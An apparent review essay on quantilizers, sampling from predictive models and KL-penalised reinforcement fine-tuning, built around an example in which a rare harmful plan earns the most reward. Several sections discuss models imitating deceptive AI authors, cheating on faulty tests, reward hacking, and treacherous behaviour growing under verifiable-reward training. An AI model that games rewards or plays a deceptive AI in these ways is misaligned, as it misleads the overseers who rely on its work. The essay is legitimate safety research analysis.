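Taylor's proof requires that the hidden part of the reward is never positive. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) analyses the case where it can be positive or negative. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus the hidden part, and uses a set of human demonstrations as the base distribution. He assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrations, because teachers may forget to include something in the reward but will usually act on it when they demonstrate the task.

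Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how large the hidden part can be:

| Hidden part of the reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | its average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximiser or plain imitation, whichever has the higher guarantee | highest proxy reward − c, or average proxy reward of the demonstrations − k |
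| No limit either way | Plain imitation | average proxy reward of the demonstrations − k |

Setting c to zero in the first row gives Taylor's case. The upper limit is needed because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can conceal hidden harms. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +100 and half have a hidden effect of −100. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer will select only harmful actions, with an average hidden effect of −100. The first row allows exactly this loss for k = 0 and c = 100.

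MIRI's announcement mentions the same weakness, that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. This could matter for actions with large and unpredictable long-term consequences. A person's decision might eventually do great good or great harm, and these possibilities may roughly cancel out across all the decisions people make. A system that can predict the consequences but selects on an incomplete score could keep most of the harm and lose the good that balanced it.

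If the hidden part instead has a lower limit of −c, a designer may as well accept that loss and take the action with the highest proxy reward, unless the demonstrations are good enough that imitation is better. If the hidden part has no limits, any departure from the demonstrations is risky, because it means taking some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. An enormous hidden loss on the first action and an offsetting gain on the second would leave the demonstrations' average unchanged but could make the strategy's result arbitrarily bad.

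Carey also compares quantilizers with methods that choose one action by adding a reward for imitation to the proxy reward. When there are very many possible actions, each has a probability close to zero in the demonstrations, so always choosing the same one multiplies its probability enormously. The hidden loss then has no limit. The same would be true of a language system that always returned a single wording, however ordinary that wording looked.

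### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that a maximiser could exploit. The agents learned from recordings of people playing.

| Task | Recordings | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
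| Hopper: move a simulated robot forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The maximisers were reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy reward. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q. He also trained a network to imitate all the recordings, which corresponds to q = 1. The methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. He trained each quantilizer five times.

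The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but the others were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. According to the abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01.

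The Hopper result shows how a flawed proxy can still be useful within the range of human behaviour. In the players' recordings, robots that leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so ranking the recordings by lean picked out better play. The maximiser went far beyond anything the players had done, to a range where leaning further no longer went with travelling further.

The pattern across tasks does not match the theory. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, the one task where the hidden part had an upper limit, since trapping the ball could lower the true reward but never raise it. Yet quantilizing did best in Hopper. Carey points out that the networks learned from a limited number of recordings and only approximated the quantilizers that the theorems describe. With q = 0.01, the top fraction is about 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball,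 which is very little data for learning a game.

A language system that uses rejection sampling avoids part of this problem because it takes its outputs straight from the base model instead of training a second network on a few selected examples. However, it has to generate and discard many outputs. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer without generating and discarding so many outputs is harder. One reply in the comments on an article about risk-averse AI from Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem. *Quantilization*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

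In tasks with many steps, selecting separately at each step can multiply the increase in probability. The post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in a known environment with a finite number of states. It includes an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so finding the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Open-ended tasks for a language model rarely come with such a complete description of the environment.

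### The objection from limited bits

One critic argues that a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser limited to strategies it can describe in log₂(1/q) bits, in that each performs as well as the other if given a fixed number of extra bits. Log₂(1/q) is the number of bits needed to pick one option out of 1/q, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 bits for q = 0.001. The critic regards quantilizers as a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and found this unsatisfactory.

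The claim can be proved in both directions. To match a quantilizer, the optimiser can use a pseudo-random generator to draw a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. A strategy from the top fraction q should appear within a small multiple of 1/q entries, so the optimiser can specify it by its number in about log₂(1/q) bits. To match the optimiser, the quantilizer needs a base distribution that favours strategies with short descriptions, such as one that generates random bits and runs them as a program. A strategy with an n-bit description then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q slightly below this probability will do at least as well as that strategy.

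Both proofs are sound under their assumptions, but the second depends heavily on the base distribution. If the base distribution consists of random programs, a few bits may be enough to specify a short program that searches for an extreme strategy and carries it out. In a model of human text, the number of bits needed to single out a plan depends on how rarely people write it. The harmful plan in the running example has a probability of one in a million, so singling it out takes about 20 bits, and a 0.1-quantilizer supplies only 3.3. The remaining 16.6 bits correspond to a probability of one in 100,000, the same result as before. If a change in the prompt or the training raised the plan's probability to one in 20, singling it out would take only 4.3 bits, and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would return it every time.

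A uniform base distribution, which gives every option the same probability, removes the protection that human behaviour is supposed to supply. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies decision rules that a change of goal can redirect from one set of outcomes to another, including a quantilizer of this kind, and argues that they tend to seek power for most goals. This is evidence against quantilizing over all possible actions, but it does not settle what happens when the base distribution makes seizing power very rare.

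Strong selection by sampling also takes a lot of compute. Each additional bit of selection halves q and doubles the expected number of draws, so 10 bits take about 1,000 draws and 20 bits about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably get more capability from training a larger model for longer, and that gaining power through selection makes the system less safe. A reply to the post accepts that quantilizing does not make a generative model safer, but argues that it is meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering.

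## The view that sampling protects little when exceptional results are requested

In the running example, only the harmful plan scores above 1. Suppose a user asks for a plan that scores above 1, and the model takes the request literally, sampling from the plans that meet it in proportion to their probability. It will write the harmful plan every time. The draw is still random and follows the learned distribution, but the request has ruled out every safe plan. Sceptics think that real requests for exceptional results also make a model more likely to write harmful plans. They add that an effective plan can do harm however a system found it, and that a model can search for the best plan within a single sample.

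### Asking for more ability

Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, develops the point about requests in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He starts with a prompt that introduces a good person's plan for a task. A single sample will probably describe what such a person would do, although the model may write as someone who only believes they are good. The sampled plan is roughly as safe as a good person's, and no more powerful. Taking over the world and solving quantum chemistry are both improbable under this distribution.

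Describing the person as extremely capable improves the plans but also makes bad outcomes more likely. The model might write as a biologist whose excellent invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Jermyn notes that giving people more ability carries the same risk, with or without AI.

Keeping only the highest-scoring of many samples weakens the protection further. The selected text might imitate an imagined biologist more capable than any now alive, or a real one on the best day of their career. It might also imitate a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. All of these would score well, but the designers had reason to trust only the ordinary good people they started with.

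Taylor's 1/q bound still holds, but exceptional results require a small q, which weakens the bound, and a prompt that asks for ability changes the base distribution it applies to. If the new prompt gives the deceptive AI's text a probability of one in 1,000, a 0.01-quantilizer could return it one time in ten.

The reader who replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers, not safer than the model they sample from, also expected the loss of safety from filtering to matter little compared with the possibility that the training distribution was never safe. On this view, Jermyn is right about very small values of q, but finding out what the distribution contains is more urgent. The reader also suggested training a second model on the filtered samples to avoid discarding so many.

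### Text that an AI might have written

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain why asking a language model for high-quality work might lead it to predict what an AI would write. A good predictor infers what kind of world would contain the prompt's text and continues accordingly. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve at other kinds of work, excellent work of those kinds will also become evidence of an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues consider text by humans fairly safe to sample, even when the humans are unusual, but they do not say the same of text by AIs.

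Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inference with text-davinci-002, the fine-tuned OpenAI model that Janus had studied. After the model wrote a short essay on the future of AI, they had it complete a sentence naming the author, and it produced "an AI writer". When the same sentence came at the beginning, it produced the name Sophia. The model may have identified its own style as typical of an AI. They also mention that fine-tuning may have trained it to describe itself as an AI, and that AI-written articles may be more likely to end with a line about authorship.

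The worrying case is an author that is both very capable and deceptive. Let π be the probability that the model gives to such an AI being behind a text before it sees how good the text is, and let h be the chance that people would produce something as good. If the AI would certainly produce it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)h}$$

With π at one in a million, the AI's share grows as the requested result becomes harder for people to achieve:

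| Chance that people produce the result | Probability that the author is the deceptive AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% |

The first row matches the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer, because the request multiplies the AI's share by ten. The third row is the threshold that Hubinger and colleagues warn about. Once people are less likely to produce a result than the deceptive AI is to exist, the model should attribute the result to the AI. The training data need not contain any such AI, since the model only has to assign some probability to one existing. The model also need not be as capable as the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying to act exactly as a malicious superintelligence would. Following that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher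 has only human abilities.

Asking for an exceptional result often produces an ordinary text under an impressive title. When Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the output was described as a full solution but contained only a general outline. A prompt can establish only that a text is presented as excellent. The calculation in the table therefore applies best to results that someone can check, such as a won chess game or a program that passes its tests.

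Hubinger and colleagues look for prompts that make an AI author less likely, for example by describing a disaster that has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Such a prompt cannot lower the probability of an AI author below the model's estimate of the chance that a deceptive AI already exists and has faked the evidence. They also consider removing AI-written text from the training data, but a powerful AI could still influence what people write. Their simplest advice is to ask for less. Developers could try increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, because asking for more than the model can do adds risk without any benefit.

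Despite these problems, they think careful prompting of predictive models is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They expect it to remain usable up to roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over several years. Beyond that level, they agree with the sceptics, because a faithful predictor would predict that an AI had produced the work.

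### Effective plans from a model without goals

A model can write a dangerous plan without imitating a malicious author. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines a text predictor with no goals and no memory between queries. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. The user asks for a better way. The model answers with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

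In the story, the user reads the script and does not run it. Veedrac then considers what it might have done if run. It might have crashed, placed a large number of orders, or grown into a mass of programs that query the model, improve one another and pursue paperclips without limit. No one trained the model to build an agent. It proposed one because agents are an effective means to many ends. In Veedrac's account, forbidding the model to act does not help much, because the model's advice on running a paperclip factory could lead to equally dangerous technology.

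The hardest part of this argument to dispute is that a plan's effects do not depend on how a system chose it. Sampling can therefore only make harmful plans rarer. In the electricity grid example from Marklund and colleagues, loosening the safety limits brings a blackout closer whether the plan came from a search or a random draw.

The story does little to settle whether sampling makes such exceptional answers rare enough. On the simulator view, the usual answer would still be a trip to the shop. Veedrac accepts that nothing in training selected for answers so much better than the training text, so a faithful predictor would give them about as rarely as they appear in its corpus. The story is more plausible for a model that developers have tuned to be helpful, like the one in the story, because the tuning favours effective answers. It is also more plausible where effective plans are already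 common in text. Programs that call a language model in a loop are now ordinary software, so a script like Veedrac's would no longer be an unusual answer.

One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it elaborates an intuition and presents it as an argument. They also rejected the idea that a system's power to optimise has nothing to do with how much it behaves like an agent. Some extreme results are harmless, such as an extraordinarily precise measurement, which is only a number. Veedrac's warning applies to open-ended tasks, where a better answer can involve doing more to the world.

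### Prediction beyond the author's ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. The fact that people wrote the training text therefore doesn't rule out sampled plans that are much more effective than a person's. Scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing their results, while a model has to predict those results from the preceding pages. Someone asked to make up nonsense words can say anything, but a predictor would need to know that person extraordinarily well to give the right word a probability of 20%. The log-loss thus keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability.

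Several readers accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. They objected to Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the training task is harder than being a human, because human tasks have no upper limit either. Another reader pointed out that the title makes a claim about the system, but facts about the training task do not establish what kind of system the training produces.

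Yudkowsky also compares the predictor to an actress playing someone prone to mistakes. She works out which mistakes the character would make and makes them, so the performance does not show how clever she is. This fits Janus's point that better prediction does not make a model's characters more competent. The model's spare ability affects the output only when something draws on it, such as a prompt that describes a brilliant planner or a training stage that rewards good results. Yudkowsky's argument removes a limit on what a sampled plan could contain, but it does not show that extreme plans are common in ordinary samples.

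### Search inside a sampled answer

A reasoning model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. It samples every token of both. For a question x, the probability of the final answer a is a sum over all the chains of thought z that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

If most of these chains compare several plans and end with the highest-scoring one, that plan can have a probability close to one. Faithful sampling would then usually return that plan, because the distribution already includes the result of the search.

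Suppose the model in the running example lists ten plans, estimates their scores correctly and answers with the best one. If the ten plans are independent draws with the original probabilities, at least one is honest in 89% of cases, and the harmful plan appears in about one case in 100,000. The selection is then as strong as in best-of-ten, even though the user sees a single sample.

Listing plans at random is also an inefficient way to search. A model can instead write an honest plan, identify changes that would raise its score, and make them. Independent sampling needs around a million draws to find the harmful plan, but a search that could reliably tell which half of the remaining possibilities held the highest-scoring plan would need only 20 steps. Real chains of thought are much less efficient than this, but the comparison shows that the number of samples a system draws can greatly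 understate how strongly it has selected for a high score.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains the general point using levels of description. People can also be described as predictors of their next sensory input, but this tells us little about how someone plans a holiday. Similarly, knowing that a model picks its tokens at random tells us little about how it settled on a plan.

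*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much models compare answers in practice, using chains of thought sampled on up to 200 questions from each of five datasets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. A sentence counted as an answer proposal if it contained an answer and the model could plausibly have stopped soon afterwards. Chains contained eight proposals on average, but in about 87% of chains every proposal gave the same answer, so the models were mostly checking an answer rather than choosing between different ones.

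These figures make it less likely that models regularly rank many candidates, at least for questions with one correct answer. A request for a plan has many acceptable answers, which leaves more room to compare candidates. The count also omits ideas that a model drops before it reaches a full proposal.

Some models compare answers before they write anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before producing a token. On multiple-choice questions, the model first spread its probability over several options and then favoured one. In 32% of cases it later switched to another option, and these switches improved accuracy by 34%. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones, the initial exploratory phase was 54% shorter. The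 model is small and was choosing among options supplied to it, so this is not evidence of a search for dangerous plans. It shows that a chain of thought may not reveal every comparison a model makes.

The danger of such a search depends on what it looks for. Hubinger and colleagues argue that, in a purely predictive model, the chain of thought is only as trustworthy as the reasoner it imitates. If the model imitates a careful engineer comparing repair plans, the engineer's concern for safety should lead it to reject harmful plans even when they score well on the stated measure. They add that step-by-step reasoning also prompts the model to imitate a good reasoner, which could come to mean an AI as AI reasoners improve. They also say that the best way for a model to divide up a problem may differ from a person's. If so, developers who want the best results have a reason to let the model move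 away from human reasoning.

### Raising the distribution in small steps

Part of the danger in Jermyn's argument comes from asking in one step for a result far outside the trusted distribution. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes raising the requested score gradually. The proposal builds on the decision transformer, a network trained on recordings of people playing a game, each labelled with its score. When asked for a high score, the network plays like a high-scoring person, so it cannot do much better than the best players. In the online version, the system keeps playing and adds its own games to the training data. The paper favours always asking for the 95th percentile of the scores recorded so far, which makes the system a quantilizer with q = 0.05 and a base distribution that gradually improves.

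The recordings can convey preferences that the score leaves out. If the human players never knock over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if breaking vases earns points. When the system finds a deceptive trick with a high score, the trick is at first untypical of its data, so the system will rarely use it, and people may have time to notice and penalise it. To slow the drift further, developers could always draw half of the data from the original human recordings.

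Repeated selection can use up this time quickly. Suppose each new model learns only from the top-scoring 5% of its predecessor's plans and matches them exactly. The harmful plan in the running example then becomes 20 times more common each round, rising from one in a million to about one in six after four rounds. After the fifth, the model writes nothing else. If half of the data always comes from the original distribution, the harmful plan becomes about ten times more common each round and reaches one in ten after five rounds. Someone reading 100 plans from each new model would probably see it by the fourth or fifth round, but would have to recognise that it was harmful. A real system could add new data more slowly.

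The proposal acknowledges that a system that learns for long enough might come to treat deception as normal, and that harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from good behaviour. It suggests experiments to see how suddenly such changes appear. In one, an agent tends a simulated tomato garden and can cheat by putting a bucket on its head. The experimenters would record whether it starts cheating all at once or over many rounds of training.

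A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* raised a familiar problem with imitation. People who avoid vases leave no recordings of what to do when very close to one, so an imitator that gets too close may behave unpredictably. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training on a model's own outputs fills the data with AI-written text, which makes the model more likely to predict AI authors in future. A gradual approach that was meant to avoid AI authors could therefore lead the model to predict them.

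Jermyn thought that gradual improvement might at least prevent a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, and he preferred it to asking directly for superhuman work. He did not find it very comforting, because he thought it entirely plausible that small steps could lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

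## Two accounts of reinforcement fine-tuning: conditioning and maximisation

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the distribution a language model samples from. Some researchers describe this as conditioning the base model on evidence about which outputs people want. On this account, the tuned model otherwise keeps the base model's tendencies, so a rare harmful plan stays rare unless the evidence favours it. Others describe fine-tuning as maximising a score, with the base model as little more than a starting point. When training includes a KL penalty, one formula covers both descriptions, and the coefficient β determines which fits.

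### The reward-tilted distribution

Let γ be the base model's distribution over whole outputs, r(a) the reward for output a, and Q the fine-tuned policy. The objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

$$J(Q) = \sum_a Q(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a Q(a) \ln \frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

Since r(a) is the same as β ln exp(r(a)/β), the two sums combine into one:

$$J(Q) = -\beta \sum_a Q(a) \ln \frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)}$$

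The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives the reward-tilted distribution:

$$P_\beta(a) = \frac{\gamma(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)}{Z}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(Q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best policy is the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof for any reward with an upper limit and any base model that assigns every output a nonzero probability.

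As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out, the last equation also implies that any policy's shortfall from the best achievable value equals the penalty coefficient β times its divergence from the tilted distribution. In the running example at β = 0.1, the best achievable value is 0.84. A policy that always writes the harmful plan falls 0.72 short, so its divergence from the tilted distribution is 7.2 nats.

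### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive keeps 90% of its weight, and a text with a 1% chance keeps 1%. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

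A real network may be unable to represent this posterior, so training searches for the closest distribution the network can represent. This is called variational inference. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Rejection sampling, for example, can approximate a similar target distribution without any training. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of matching a target distribution. He also reports that using human preferences from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using them only in fine-tuning.

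Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty, more than the pursuit of reward, explains why the standard recipe works. Training on reward without a penalty makes the model's output degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without using reinforcement learning get comparable results. A blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up repeating the word as often as possible, even though one mention earned the full reward and many ordinary sentences contain it.

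Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that a model fine-tuned on human feedback is still a predictive model, acting as the base model would under some condition. They think the mathematics, if it holds in practice, supports the hypothesis, but developers would still have to find out which condition they had imposed. A reward for having a cat in the camera frame corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest calculating the reward as the logarithm of an estimated probability, as in the offensiveness example, or at least capping it to limit how far the update can go.

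Even on the conditioning account, the update can be large. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, training at β = 0.1 is like counting the same evidence ten times. One reader of *Interactions with other approaches* suggested that the penalties developers use are so weak that training amounts to seeing each example 50 times. In the running example, the evidence counted once favours the harmful plan over the honest ones by a factor of only 1.65, but counting it 25 times is enough to overcome prior odds of 200,000 to one against the harmful plan.

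### Fine-tuning as maximisation

As β falls, exp(r/β) grows fastest for the highest reward, so the tilted distribution concentrates on the answers that earn it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising expected reward. The KL term only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune its weight carefully.

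The forum post *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* describes a model trained on human feedback as an agent that steers text towards favoured continuations. Its author prefers to apply the decision transformer's method to texts labelled with human ratings, then ask for a rating that people often achieve. Like quantilization, this exploits the raters less than pursuing the highest rating does, but the author admits that asking for an extreme rating would bring back the exploitation.

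A commenter on the blog version of Korbak and colleagues' paper argued that concentrating on one answer is not a fault, because the best action is usually not random. In this view, developers who want ten different answers should reward variety, and keeping the model close to web text is a hack. Another commenter replied that this assumes reliable feedback, and that if developers never learn to reward what they really want, staying close to existing text is an important defence against exploiting the reward's errors. The two sides also disagree about whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a predictor.

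Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models to reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. The system also replaces the learned reward model, which a policy can exploit, with a check that scores the final answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Using an automatic test to supply the score is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

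### The running example at different values of β

Applying the tilting formula to the three kinds of plan gives these probabilities:

| β | Fails | Succeeds honestly | Succeeds by serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.04 | almost 0 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.03 | almost 0 | 1% | 99% |

At β = 0.1, the conditioning account describes the result well, because the model has nearly stopped failing and the harmful plan has a probability of about 0.0007. At β = 0.03, with the same base model, reward and formula, that probability is about 0.99, and the maximisation account fits better. The harmful plan overtakes the honest ones at about β = 0.041, so a developer who weakened the penalty to remove the last few failures could cross that point for very little benefit.

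*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a general condition for such a takeover. If the top-scoring option has base probability p and leads every other option by at least Δ, it holds a share of at least 1 − ε whenever

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} \ge \ln \frac{(1-p)(1-\epsilon)}{p\,\epsilon}$$

For the harmful plan to hold 99%, the right-hand side is 18.4, which a lead of 0.5 satisfies for any β up to 0.027. (The exact figure is about 0.030, because the condition ignores how badly the failing plans score.)

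The overtaking point depends on the logarithm of the harmful plan's probability, so making the plan much rarer lowers the point only modestly. Making it a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, would lower the point from 0.041 to 0.026. Halving the plan's reward lead over the honest plans instead would lower it to 0.020. Once fine-tuning is strong, a small correction to the reward can therefore do more to prevent harm than a very large reduction in the base model's probability of harm.

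### When harm earns no extra reward

If the harmful plan scored 1, the same as an honest one, the formula would multiply both probabilities by the same amount, so the odds of harm against honest success would stay at 1 to 200,000 for every β above zero. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the base model conditioned on success, which is also what a quantilizer with q = 0.2 produces here. At β = 0 this protection disappears. Dymetman notes that average reward is then the same for every policy that always succeeds, whether it preserves the base model's variety or writes the same answer each time. A policy that always succeeds by causing serious harm would also get that average reward.

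Pass-or-fail rewards produce many such ties, which seems to favour the conditioning account, but a network may not be able to reach the ideal distribution. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and stays close to the base model's proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With his numbers, the second policy scores higher on the objective once β drops below about 0.06. Weakening the penalty can therefore make the policy collapse onto a few valid answers for a slightly higher success rate, instead of approaching the conditioned base model.

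Approaches can also differ in average score even when all successful outputs score the same. Suppose an honest approach passes the tests half the time and a harmful one always passes. If training can pick out the honest attempts that will pass, the harmful approach's odds at most double. But if training can change only how often the model tries each approach, the approaches have average scores of 0.5 and 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives the optimum for choices between strategies, which is the tilting formula applied to those averages. At β = 0.03, the harmful approach's odds would then increase by a factor of about 17 million. A pass-or-fail reward therefore offers much less protection on tasks where honest work is unreliable.

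### Imitation, competence and the sources of good behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that models behave well largely because they imitate people. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, so a model that sees a certain word follow a certain context learns to write that word in that context. By contrast, a person who watches someone join a queue learns what queuing achieves, but joins only if they want that result. A language model copies the polite behaviour in its training text without needing a reason, and people in that text are seldom friendly as the first step in a ruthless scheme.

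Byrnes uses made-up probabilities to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. In his example, the chance of producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On these figures, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of selection and later training supplies eight. He concludes that later training mostly favours some existing patterns of behaviour over others, though he expects this to stop being true if reinforcement learning grows enough. Even eight bits can matter a great deal for a rare behaviour. They multiply its probability by about 300, which would raise the probability of the harmful plan in the running example from one in a million to about one in 3,300.

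Byrnes then divides a base model's behaviour into nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that turns to betrayal if an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence. Byrnes calls training on human feedback a "gentle thumb on the scale". Human raters penalise the third kind of behaviour but cannot tell the first two apart, so both grow in the same proportion. This is the tied case of the tilting formula, in which training preserves the base model's odds between the two.

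Verifiable rewards are different because they select for competence by any means that passes the check. Byrnes expects this to make treacherous behaviour more common and sincere behaviour less common. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, and he accepts that some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating. Better tasks might produce the same competence with less loss of honesty, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the loss entirely.

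In terms of the formula, his argument holds only if dishonest methods earn more reward than honest ones during training. Faulty tests clearly can reward cheating in this way. It is less clear that they favour models waiting for a chance to betray people, because waiting earns no extra reward until a chance comes up in training. The users' reports are therefore better evidence for his claim about cheating than for his claim about treachery.

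Byrnes also answers the objection that strong optimisation against a reward model produces gibberish, such as one word repeated forever, and so makes a model less capable instead of dangerous. He agrees that this happens to current language models, and says the reason is that the optimisation damages abilities they gained in pretraining. His essay is mainly about future systems, which he expects to acquire their abilities through reinforcement learning, without imitating human text. If language models ever become that capable, he thinks they will do so by relying more on reward and less on internet text, so the text that makes them behave well will have less influence as their ability grows.

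### Predictions that could separate the accounts

At a known β and with perfect training, the accounts agree, because they describe the same distribution. They differ over what real training does:

| | Conditioning | Maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Equally rewarded answers keep the base model's proportions | Answers narrow to a few, even when others earn the same reward |
| Rare behaviour with no extra reward | Stays as rare as before, relative to other successes | Tends to disappear |
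| Rare behaviour with extra reward | Rises by a fixed factor set by its lead and β | Takes over once training finds it and has time to reinforce it |
| Longer training | Settles at a fixed distribution | Keeps moving towards higher reward |

Diversity offers a fairly sharp test of the two accounts. With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted distribution never makes success on a problem less likely than it was under the base model, so the fine-tuned model should solve at least as many problems when both models get the same large number of attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, success on a single attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the share solved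 within 1,024 attempts instead rose from 34% to 51% for one of the models.

A fall in that share is evidence against exact conditioning on each problem, but Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation that still treats training as a form of conditioning. In their theory, training on some problems changes which strategies the model prefers on others. With a vanishingly small penalty, the model behaves on a new problem like the base model conditioned on the strategies that training favoured, which may not include one that solves the problem. Results on the training problems would test exact conditioning more directly.

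Detecting rare behaviour takes far more samples than researchers usually draw. According to *SAGE* (2026), the penalised objective raises the probability of rare successful answers only in proportion to their original probability, so training tends to neglect them. Cheng and colleagues add that with no penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were initially most probable. They also found that 12.7% of one fine-tuned model's answers used an approach missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This does not show that training invented the approach, because an approach the base model uses once in 100 answers has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16.

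Training can reinforce a rare plan only after sampling it. Each run in the same study lasted 200 steps, with 16 answers to each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million answers. A plan with a constant one-in-a-million chance on every problem would have about an 80% chance of being sampled at least once. A single appearance raises its probability only slightly, so a short run may end with the harmful plan still rare even where the optimum would make it nearly certain.

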